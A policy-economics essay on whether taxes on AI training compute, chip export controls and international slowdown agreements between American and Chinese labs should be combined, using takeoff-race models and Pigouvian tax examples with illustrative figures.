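Chinese labs have already made a similar move to get around American export controls. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that demand for advanced American chips fell sharply in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where data centres rented computing to Chinese companies. A modest tax would probably move less training, because those companies were avoiding a ban rather than a higher price.

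Congress could prevent most of this offshoring by taxing American companies on all the training compute they use, wherever the chips are. An agreement has the same effect without a special rule, because a member that trained in Malaysia would still be breaking its promise.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would weaken both a training tax and an agreement to slow down. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong said that their use had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive". If labs passed a tax on to customers, more customers would switch to open-weight models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* points out that releasing open weights also helps Chinese developers that lack the chips to serve customers, since American hosts such as Hugging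 Face can run the models for them.

A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed model succeeded in six or seven.

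The third channel is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Distillation transfers less when American labs slow down, because there is less new to copy.

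A tax on chips in the United States leaks more than an agreement that causes the same delay, because the tax also drives training abroad. But an agreement could leak more in total, because it could delay the labs for years, whereas a 100 percent tax would delay them only for months. A foreign developer would therefore have much more time to catch up under an agreement.

### The gap in late 2026

American developers are still ahead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. In May 2026 the American government's testing centre put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the centre probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap.

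The rankings change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth by mid-September. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### When a slower leader is overtaken

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign follower to his model of the takeoff. The follower starts six months behind and races at full speed whatever the leader does. It advances through its own research, at a speed a, and through diffusion, which is the spread of the leader's knowledge. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap, G, each month. If the leader halts, and the follower's own speed stays constant, the follower catches up after T months:

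T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind, its own research adds 4 points a month and diffusion closes 12 percent of the remaining gap each month. Catching up takes about eleven and a half months, not the six or so implied by the follower's initial gain of 16 points a month, because diffusion weakens as the gap closes.

If the leader slows down instead of halting, whether the follower catches up depends on the leader's speed. If the leader progresses by 10 points a month, the gap shrinks towards 50 points and the follower never catches up, but if the leader then halted, the follower would catch up in less than eight months. If the leader progresses by less than 4 points a month, which is the speed of the follower's own research, the follower eventually overtakes it unless the leader finishes first.

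In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, a halted leader stays ahead for 12 months, and diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan derives the 81 percent from the 12 months and the follower's six-month lag, both of which are the AI Futures Project's judgments, so it is not a measurement. If a halted leader stayed ahead for only six months, the same reasoning would give diffusion no role.

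The leader keeps its lead if it spends at least 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research. American labs would choose only 0.06 percent under a common rule, and the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. A 12-month slowdown of the kind Amodei wants would use 7.7 percent, which is enough to keep the lead. Any likely tax would also leave research above the minimum. If labs kept their total spending fixed, a tax would have to reach about 5,700 percent to push research from half of their compute to below 0.86 percent.

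### Rules that protect one country and endanger the world

A leader can stay ahead without making the world safer, because a catastrophe can also start in the follower's labs. In Gan's model, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. With such a follower, two rules that make the leader safer raise the risk for everyone. With no follower, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and a delay before new models may do AI research lowers it to 68 percent. The table shows the results when the follower races.

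| Rule in the leading country | Catastrophe starts with the leader | Catastrophe starts with the follower | World total | World total if the follower's danger outlasts the leader's takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Delay before new models do research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| 2.5% of compute for capability research | 24% | 33% | 57% | 83% |
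| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling and the delay slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, leaving two highly dangerous programmes instead of one. Limits on research compute spread the slowdown over the whole takeoff, which reduces this danger. A tax at a constant percentage would also slow the labs throughout, so it resembles the compute limits more than the ceiling.

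The fourth column assumes that when one country finishes its takeoff, the danger in both countries ends, for example because the winner uses its AI to defend everyone. The last column drops that assumption, and no rule in the leading country then brings the risk in the table below 83 percent. The risk therefore depends mostly on what the follower does. If the follower does as much for safety as the leader, the risk under a compute limit that delays the takeoff by a year falls from 90 to 51 percent.

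### Why a pause gets harder to keep

A pause by both countries can last longer than a pause by one. In Gan's model, the leader can pause alone for at most 12 months without losing its lead, which leaves a 29 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by both countries would lower the risk only to 27 percent, but a 24-month joint pause would lower it to 7 percent. The 7 percent figure assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger for both, and without that assumption the risk is 79 percent.

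Each country would still be tempted to advance in secret. Gan assigns invented values to each country's outcomes: 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 for a country that advances in secret and is not caught in time. If its rival catches it in time, the rival restarts its own research and the cheat gets 1.0. With these values, cheating has a lower expected value than complying if the chance of being caught in time is above 32 percent.

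The longer a pause on research lasts, the less time a follower would need to catch up by cheating. The pause does not stop labs from installing chips to serve customers, so a follower that cheats later has more compute to cheat with, even though neither country's models have improved. It would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later and 5.7 months if it began after two years.

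Inspections therefore have to improve. At the start, inspectors can take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, but after two years they must find one within 15 months on average. In Gan's example, neither country will pay for inspections that would find a programme in less than 18 months on average, because they would cost more than the country gains from the pause, so the agreement stops being worthwhile 18.9 months after it begins.

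| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never holds |

No evidence supports the values Gan gives the outcomes, so the dates are only illustrations. The conclusion that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from the growth of compute. An agreement that also limited the number of chips would slow the shrinkage. A chip tax charged by both countries could therefore help here, although it does not have this use against a single lab's research.

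The threat to restart must also be believable. Under the catastrophe risks in Gan's own scenario, where racing carries an 80 percent chance of disaster, the leader would at first rather let a cheater go ahead than join the race. The pause then works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4. If the danger is much lower, countries gain less from pausing and will pay very little for inspections.

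### Whether rivals have to race

President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the reasoning behind this view as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

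They dispute the numbers because racing raises the chance that a country loses control of its own AI, and because a rival that expects to be dominated may start a war to prevent it. The winner of the race would suffer those losses too. They also doubt that developing AGI first would let a country dominate everyone else. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence its opponent's choice.

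Chinese behaviour gives some support to both sides. Xi Jinping has spent heavily on making China self-sufficient in AI. But his minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI could threaten the country through cyberattacks and even challenge its governance. Chen named Claude and GPT as tools that hostile forces could use, so this fear could lead China either to seek limits or to build stronger models of its own.

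Rivals have agreed to limits before. Gan cites the strategic arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement on emissions. A 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty separated gathering information, judging whether cheating mattered and responding in time. Gan's model is mostly about the last. He also thinks an AI pause would have advantages over many treaties because the shared stake is very large and there are only two main parties.

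The nuclear comparison is limited because a treaty that freezes the number of warheads also freezes most of the danger, whereas the means of breaking out of an AI pause keep growing while it lasts. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose secrets and so threaten a country's security. Gan's inspections cost only money, but real inspectors reading research logs might learn how the leader trains its models. The follower would catch up faster if it got that knowledge.

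### Chip controls and a border levy

Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the democracies' lead, which he would like to be "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his requests: no sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling and an end to unauthorised distillation.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened US export controls by replacing a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. The bureau later tightened the rules on renting computing power. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. Jones Day's *United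 States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when somebody else uses the computing power to train models for such a company. Operators that already rent to Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

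Early signs suggest that the controls work, at least for now. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.ai's next flagship model was already late, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot responded by looking for computing power in Europe, where the rule also applies, and by distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

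Gan's model roughly estimates how much such measures help an agreement. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, lengthens the time it needs to catch a halted leader from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months. The leader can then pause for longer, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 29 to 24 percent in the first case and to 18 percent in the second. Labs that want room to slow down may therefore gain more from guarding their methods and outputs than from chip controls, if diffusion matters as much as Gan assumes.

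The controls can also make an agreement harder to reach and maintain. A country that expects to lose a race has more reason to sign, but in Gan's game it gains less from signing if the leader would gain most of the control in a race. In that game, raising the leader's share of control from 50 to 55 percent shortens the longest possible pause from 18.9 to 10.8 months. China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons need. The controls also push Chinese labs towards Huawei's chips, over which the United States has less control. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

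The November rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had backed a bill to extend its authority.

A border levy would charge foreign developers for the training compute behind the models they sell in the United States. The European Union similarly charges importers of steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them, so that foreign producers don't gain from avoiding Europe's carbon price. The American levy would work best on a company that sells access to its model from its own servers. It would hardly affect a model offered as a free download, which has no price or customs declaration, unless the government charged the American companies that host it.

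Officials would also have to know how much compute a Chinese lab had used, and the lab would have no reason to tell them. Even a perfect levy would only protect American labs' sales at home. A Chinese lab such as Moonshot could still train a dangerous model and sell it outside the United States.

Taxing chips before they leave the United States would reach foreign training more directly, but the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports. Export licences avoid this obstacle because they limit quantities rather than charge money, and their records could help the government tax American labs' training overseas. Suppliers now have to ask which companies a foreign data centre serves. If the government required the same checks for American customers, it could tax a lab's training in Malaysia almost as easily as its training in Texas.

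## Whether a tax on top of an agreement makes developers too cautious

A government that can tax its labs' training compute, at home or in Malaysia, could also let them agree on a slower pace. Each measure slows development on its own, so a tax that suits racing labs may be too high for labs that have agreed to hold back. In the earlier example of the faster month, the correct tax of 100 included 60 for rivals' losses, which developers already take into account when they decide together. But in that example, a developer could only accept or decline one faster month. Showing how overcautious labs might become requires a model in which they choose how much compute to use.

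No published model seems to combine a compute tax with an agreement among AI developers to slow down. Gan compares racing labs with labs that maximise their joint profit, but includes no tax. The labs in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* face a changing price of compute but never cooperate. The closest model is Kapelko's, which has a matchmaker, but there the labs cooperate to go faster and the charge counteracts their cooperation. A slowdown agreement and a tax both slow labs down. If a deal that speeds labs up should be charged for the harm it adds, a deal that slows them down should get a discount, which could be calculated using a method from older work on pollution.

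### A polluter that already makes too little

Simpson, in *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly* (1995), credits the economist James Buchanan with showing in 1969 that a monopolist should pay a pollution tax lower than the harm it does. A monopolist already produces too little, and a tax makes it produce even less by raising its costs.

Suppose a region has one cement plant. The first tonne would sell for 100, and each further tonne lowers the price of all the cement by 1. A tonne costs 20 to make, and its dust does 60 worth of harm to the neighbours. The best output is 20 tonnes, where the price of 80 equals the production cost plus the harm. Without a tax, many competing plants would make 80 tonnes in total, and a tax of 60 a tonne would bring them down to 20. The single plant makes only 40 tonnes without a tax, and a tax of 60 would cut that to 10. A tax of 40 would bring its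 output to the best level of 20.

Barnett (1980), in *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly*, gave the general formula:

tax = harm per unit of pollution − (price − marginal cost) × (extra output per extra unit of pollution)

Marginal cost is what the next tonne costs the firm, including the tax. At the best output, the works sells each tonne at 80, spends 20 to make it and pays 40 in tax. The price is therefore 20 above marginal cost, and the right tax is 60 − 20 = 40. The last factor is 1 here because every tonne produces the same amount of dust. If the works could fit a filter and keep making cement, the factor would be smaller and the right tax closer to the full 60. Likewise, a lab that can cut dangerous work without giving up much that customers value needs a smaller discount on the tax.

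Simpson extends the analysis to two competing firms. If the firms are identical, the discount is smaller than a monopolist's because competition has already lowered the price. The right tax can exceed the harm when the firms differ, because it can shift production from a less efficient firm to a more efficient one. This is clearest when one firm has its own process that releases no pollution.

Labs that set a joint pace resemble the single cement works. Racing labs go faster than ordinary competitors would, because each also gains by taking business from the others. So when labs stop racing and start cooperating, the tax has to change by more than it would if ordinary competitors did the same.

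### The same problem with three labs

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. It covers a single period and treats harm as a cost per unit of compute. It leaves out catastrophes that could end the game and safety research that could make delay useful.

- X is the total training compute that all the labs use.
- a − X is the price that customers pay for what one unit of compute yields. It starts near a and falls by 1 with each further unit.
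- c is what a unit of compute costs a lab.
- d is the harm that each unit does to people outside the industry.
- b is the business that a lab takes from its rivals with each unit it uses.
- n is the number of labs, all alike.
- t is the tax on each unit of compute.

One more unit is worth a − X to customers and costs society c + d. The business that a lab takes cancels out, because its rivals lose the same amount. The best pace, X*, is where the next unit is worth exactly what it costs:

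X* = a − c − d

A racing lab counts the price, the cost, the tax and the business it takes. It also counts the fall in price, but only on its own units, which are X/n of the total. It stops when:

a − X − c − t + b − X/n = 0

To find the tax that stops racing labs at the best pace, put X* in place of X. Since a − c equals X* + d, this leaves:

right tax for racing labs = d + b − X*/n

Labs that decide together ignore b, because it only moves money between them. They count the fall in price on all X units, and stop when:

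a − X − c − t − X = 0

Substituting in the same way gives:

right tax for labs that have agreed = d − X*

This is Barnett's formula, because at the best pace the difference between the price and the labs' marginal cost is X*.

In this example, a − c is 100, b is 20 and n is 3. Racing labs use three quarters of 120 − t, and labs that have agreed use half of 100 − t. Society's gain is the value to customers minus cost and harm, or X* × X − X²/2. The tax drops out because it only moves money from labs to the government. The table compares a moderate harm of 40 per unit, where the best pace is 60, with a severe harm of 70, where the best pace is 30.

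| Policy | Compute, harm of 40 | Society's gain, harm of 40 | Compute, harm of 70 | Society's gain, harm of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, no tax | 90 | 1,350 | 90 | −1,350 |
| Right tax for racing labs (40 or 80) | 60 | 1,800 | 30 | 450 |
| Agreement alone | 50 | 1,750 | 50 | 250 |
| Agreement plus the racing labs' tax | 30 | 1,350 | 10 | 250 |
| Agreement plus the right tax for it (−20 or 40) | 60 | 1,800 | 30 | 450 |

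With a harm of 40, the tax does best and the agreement comes close behind. Combining them leaves society no better off than the race, because the combination's 30 units is as far below the best pace as the race's 90 is above it. If the harm were any lower, the combination would be worse than doing nothing.

When the harm is 70, labs under the agreement alone still move too fast, so some additional tax is needed. A tax of 40 brings them to the best pace. A tax of 80 is the right rate for racing labs, but keeping it after the labs sign the agreement slows them to a pace of 10. That is too cautious, and society gains no more than it did from the agreement alone.

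At a harm of 50, which is between these two cases, the agreement alone gives exactly the best pace and any tax is too much. Something like this can happen in the fuller model of Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), whose *AI Safety and Competition* studies when firms deploy AI systems. In their model, competition can make firms deploy too early even when firms maximising joint profit would have the same incentives as society. In that case an agreement would be enough. Choi and colleagues also find that firms sometimes delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, and then a tax would slow firms that were already too slow.

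### Lowering the tax when the labs agree

When all the labs sign and keep to the joint-profit pace, the tax should fall by the difference between the two formulas:

reduction = b + X* × (1 − 1/n)

The term b is the charge for taking rivals' business, and labs no longer take it. The rest makes up for the market power they gain by acting as one seller. In the example, the reduction is 60 when the harm is 40 and 40 when the harm is 70.

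With the lower harm, the reduction turns the tax into a subsidy of 20. A government is unlikely to pay labs to train faster, and it would lose little by setting the tax at zero instead, because the agreement alone achieves 1,750 of a possible 1,800.

Officials also need to know less if labs have agreed to slow down. To tax racing labs correctly, they have to estimate b, the strength of the contest for customers, which may be as hard to measure as the harm. If b were 60 instead of 20, the right tax on racing labs would rise from 80 to 120, but the right tax on labs that had agreed would still be 40. Gan's estimates suggest that the contest matters a great deal.

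If an agreement only partly works, the tax should fall by less than it would under a fully effective one. If signing moves the labs halfway from racing to maximising their joint profit, so that each counts half of what it costs its rivals, the tax should fall by half as much. With a harm of 70, that means a tax of 60.

The tax reduction should depend on what labs do, because otherwise they would gain by signing an agreement they did not mean to keep. Suppose the government cuts the tax from 80 to 40 when the labs sign, and the labs keep racing. Compute rises from 30 to 60, each lab is 100 better off, and society's gain falls from 450 to zero. A safer rule is to collect the full tax and refund part of it once auditors confirm that research has slowed. The published shares that Larsen and Dean propose could serve as evidence if labs also disclosed their total compute.

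Even when the tax is set correctly in both cases, the agreement changes who gets the money. With a harm of 70, a tax of 80 on racing labs and a tax of 40 on labs that have agreed to slow down both lead to 30 units of compute. The government collects 2,400 from the racing labs and 1,200 from the labs that have agreed, which keep the difference. Together, the labs lose 300 if they race and earn 900 if they agree. So labs that expect a tax have a strong commercial reason to offer a slowdown in its place, whatever they think about the danger.

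A tax on profits could take some of that money back. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* discusses a rent tax, which would recapture the extraordinary gains of firms that face little competition because few rivals can obtain enough compute, energy and talent. A 30 percent tax on profits would not change the pace, since the pace that earns labs the most before the tax also earns them the most after it. But labs without profits would pay nothing, and the paper warns that firms restructure to stay below any size threshold for the tax.

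### Whether the tax helps the agreement last

A tax could make up for excess caution if it also made labs less likely to cheat. In the model, the tax makes cheating less profitable but also makes a return to racing less painful, and these effects cancel out.

Without a tax, each lab earns 833 a month under the agreement. A lab that cheats for a month, using the most profitable amount of compute, earns 1,544, a gain of 711. If its rivals then go back to racing, each lab earns 300 a month, so the lab that cheated loses 533 each month. The race has to last about 1.3 months to cancel the gain. With a tax of 40, the lab gains 400 by cheating and loses 300 for each month of racing, so the race again has to last about 1.3 months. This length is the same at any tax that leaves all the labs training.

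The tax does help if someone else punishes cheating. The deposit needed to deter a month of undetected cheating is 711 without the tax and 400 with it. A tax therefore works better with a contract that courts enforce than with an agreement that relies on the threat of a new race.

### Other kinds of labs and agreements

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In every row, the harm is 70 and the best pace is 30. The last column shows how much compute the labs use if the government leaves the tax at the rate that was right when they were racing.

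| What changes | Right tax while labs race | Right tax after the agreement | Compute if the tax stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Labs bear half of the harm | 68 | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement ends only the contest for business | 80 | 60 | 15 |
| Agreement sets a ceiling of 50, and labs compete beneath it | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Only two of the three labs sign | 80 | 70 | 23 |

The danger of too much caution grows if labs bear part of the harm. Suppose half of the harm of 70 falls equally on the three labs, whichever of them caused it. A racing lab considers only its own third of that half, but labs that decide together consider all of it. The agreement then brings them to 32.5 units, almost the best pace, and adding the old tax would stop training altogether.

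In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine an extreme form of this, in which a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has already built. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops and is sure the other is rational, neither needs a tax to make it stop. If they are less sure of each other's rationality, they could either stop at once or race to ruin. Likewise, in Fudenberg and Koh's later model of pacing, if firms already keep their capability within the safety level, a tax that slowed them further would not make them safer.

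How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. In a catastrophe that struck everyone, the labs would bear only a tiny part of the harm. The example in which they bear half of it fits smaller disasters better, such as one that led governments to shut down the industry but left most other people unharmed.

### A ceiling instead of a joint decision

Labs can agree about research and still compete for customers, and the effect then depends on what they agree. If they set total research to maximise joint profit, the example hardly changes, because they still take into account that more capable models sell for less, even if each lab later sets its own prices. In the earlier example of two firms that invest in quality, coordinating only investment reduced investment slightly more than coordinating everything did.

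A narrower agreement might end only the contest for business, for example by having the labs release comparable models on the same dates so that none gained customers by being first. Each lab would still choose its own compute and would consider how the fall in price affected its own revenue, but not the other labs' revenue. The right tax then falls by only b, from 80 to 60.

A fixed ceiling removes the problem when harm is severe. Suppose the labs may use at most 50 units in total, split equally, and may not coordinate any further. With a tax of 80, they would use 30 units even without the ceiling, which is the right pace. When the harm and the tax are both 40, they would use 60 units without the ceiling, so it limits them to 50. That is slightly too slow, but much better than the 30 they would use if they decided jointly. Only the stricter of the tax and the ceiling affects the pace.

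Calero's proposal for a progressive tax below a hard cap on research compute works this way, since the companies beneath the cap keep competing. Larsen and Dean's limit on capability research also sets a ceiling. The model here leaves out what customers would gain from the chips that such a limit frees.

With a tax of 80, the labs would want to lower the ceiling, because each loses 100 at a total of 30 units but would earn 33 if together they cut the total to 10. A government that allows a ceiling therefore has to stop the labs from jointly lowering it without permission, so officials have a reason besides prices to watch the labs' meetings. Each lab should remain free to do less on its own.

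### When some labs stay out

If two labs sign an agreement and a third stays out, the third offsets about half of their cut. The two signers reduce their compute from 60 to 33 units, but the outsider raises its own from 30 to 43 because it faces less competition, so the total falls only from 90 to about 77. Because the agreement restrains compute so little, the tax should hardly change. Leaving it at 80 gives 23 units of compute, and society loses only 22 of a possible 450.

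The outcome is different if the outsider is abroad and pays no tax. Suppose the harm is 40 and the government charges the two labs that signed a tax of 40. Their combined compute falls from 33 to 7 units, while the foreign lab's rises from 43 to 57. The total is about 63, close to the best pace of 60, but the foreign lab now does nearly nine tenths of the training. The model assumes that a unit of compute does the same harm wherever it is used. If the foreign lab is in fact less careful, the tax makes the two domestic labs too cautious without making the world as a whole cautious enough.

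A tax can also leave labs too little money for safety, which is a different problem from going too slowly. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a tax backfires when the number of firms is below a critical level. The model does not include a slowdown agreement, but labs that decide together behave more like a few firms than like many. If an agreement had the same effect as reducing the number of firms below that level, a tax on all their compute that had lowered the risk on arrival would start to raise it.

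### Harm that rises steeply, and harm nobody knows

If harm rises smoothly with compute, the rule for lowering the tax stays the same, except that d is now the harm from one more unit of compute at the best pace. Mistakes in either direction cause larger losses, so combining the tax with the agreement is still no better than the agreement alone.

A sudden jump in harm makes going too fast much worse than going too slow. Suppose each unit does 40 of harm up to a total of 60 units and 140 beyond that. The best pace is still 60. The tax, the agreement and the combination give the same results as before because none of them exceeds 60 units, but society's gain from the race falls from 1,350 to −1,650. Going 30 units too slow now reduces society's gain by 450, compared with 3,450 for going 30 units too fast.

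Under these conditions, having both measures is partly insurance. The next table shows society's average gain when things may go wrong, with the same jump in harm and the same tax of 40.

| | Tax alone | Agreement alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as planned | 1,800 | 1,750 | 1,350 |
| Agreement has an even chance of collapsing | 1,800 | 50 | 1,575 |
| Also an even chance that b is 60, not 20 | 75 | −1,038 | 713 |

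In the last row, a tax set for a mild contest doesn't stop labs from crossing the line in a fierce contest, and nothing restrains them if an agreement collapses. Each measure can then make up for the other's failure, so the combination moves from last place to first.

A higher tax would be even better insurance. A tax of 80 without any agreement gives an average gain of 1,575 in the last row, because it keeps the labs at or below 60 units however fierce the contest is. Using both therefore makes the most sense when officials cannot set the tax that high, which may well be the case. Gan's takeoff model implies that delaying the labs by a year would take a tax of hundreds of percent if their spending stays fixed. A tax that Congress might pass would probably be far below the right one for racing labs. If the harm is severe, a small tax on top of an agreement does some good. With a harm of 70,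 a tax of 10 moves labs that have agreed from 50 units to 45, which is closer to the best pace of 30.

Uncertainty about the harm does not by itself change the rule. If the harm is equally likely to be 40 or 70, and officials have to set the tax before they find out which, they should use the average of 55. The best pace is then 45, and the right tax falls from 60 to 10 when the labs agree to slow down. If officials forget to lower the tax, the pace drops to 20, so developers are still too cautious.

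A small chance of enormous harm weakens the result most. Suppose the harm per unit is 40 with a probability of 95 percent and 1,000 with a probability of 5 percent. The average is 88, so the best pace is only 12 units. The right tax is 104 for racing labs and 76 for labs that have agreed. Keeping the tax at 104 after an agreement would stop training completely, a loss of 72 compared with the best pace. An agreement without a tax would lose 722, and a race without one would lose 3,042.

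If those odds are plausible, leaving the tax unadjusted is a small mistake, and cutting it in return for an agreement that later fails would be a more serious one. But if the harm is moderate and well understood, the unadjusted tax could cancel all the gains from the agreement.

Simpson gives a practical reason for not adjusting taxes too finely. Economists can justify a rate above or below the harm by changing their assumptions about how firms compete, and officials can almost never tell which assumptions fit an industry. He concludes that a tax equal to the harm may be the best rule in practice. In the example, a tax of 70 on racing labs facing a harm of 70 comes within 28 of the best possible gain of 450, without requiring an estimate of b. On labs that have agreed, the same tax results in 15 units and a gain 113 below the best possible.

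His advice suits an industry where firms might be colluding in secret better than one that has announced a slowdown. Officials who have read a signed agreement, and auditors' reports on whether labs are keeping it, know which of the two formulas is closer to the truth. They should be wary of the labs' advice about the tax rate. In Simpson's model, one of the two firms may want a higher tax because it hurts the rival more, and that firm's preferred rate is normally so high that customers and producers together would gain from a lower one.
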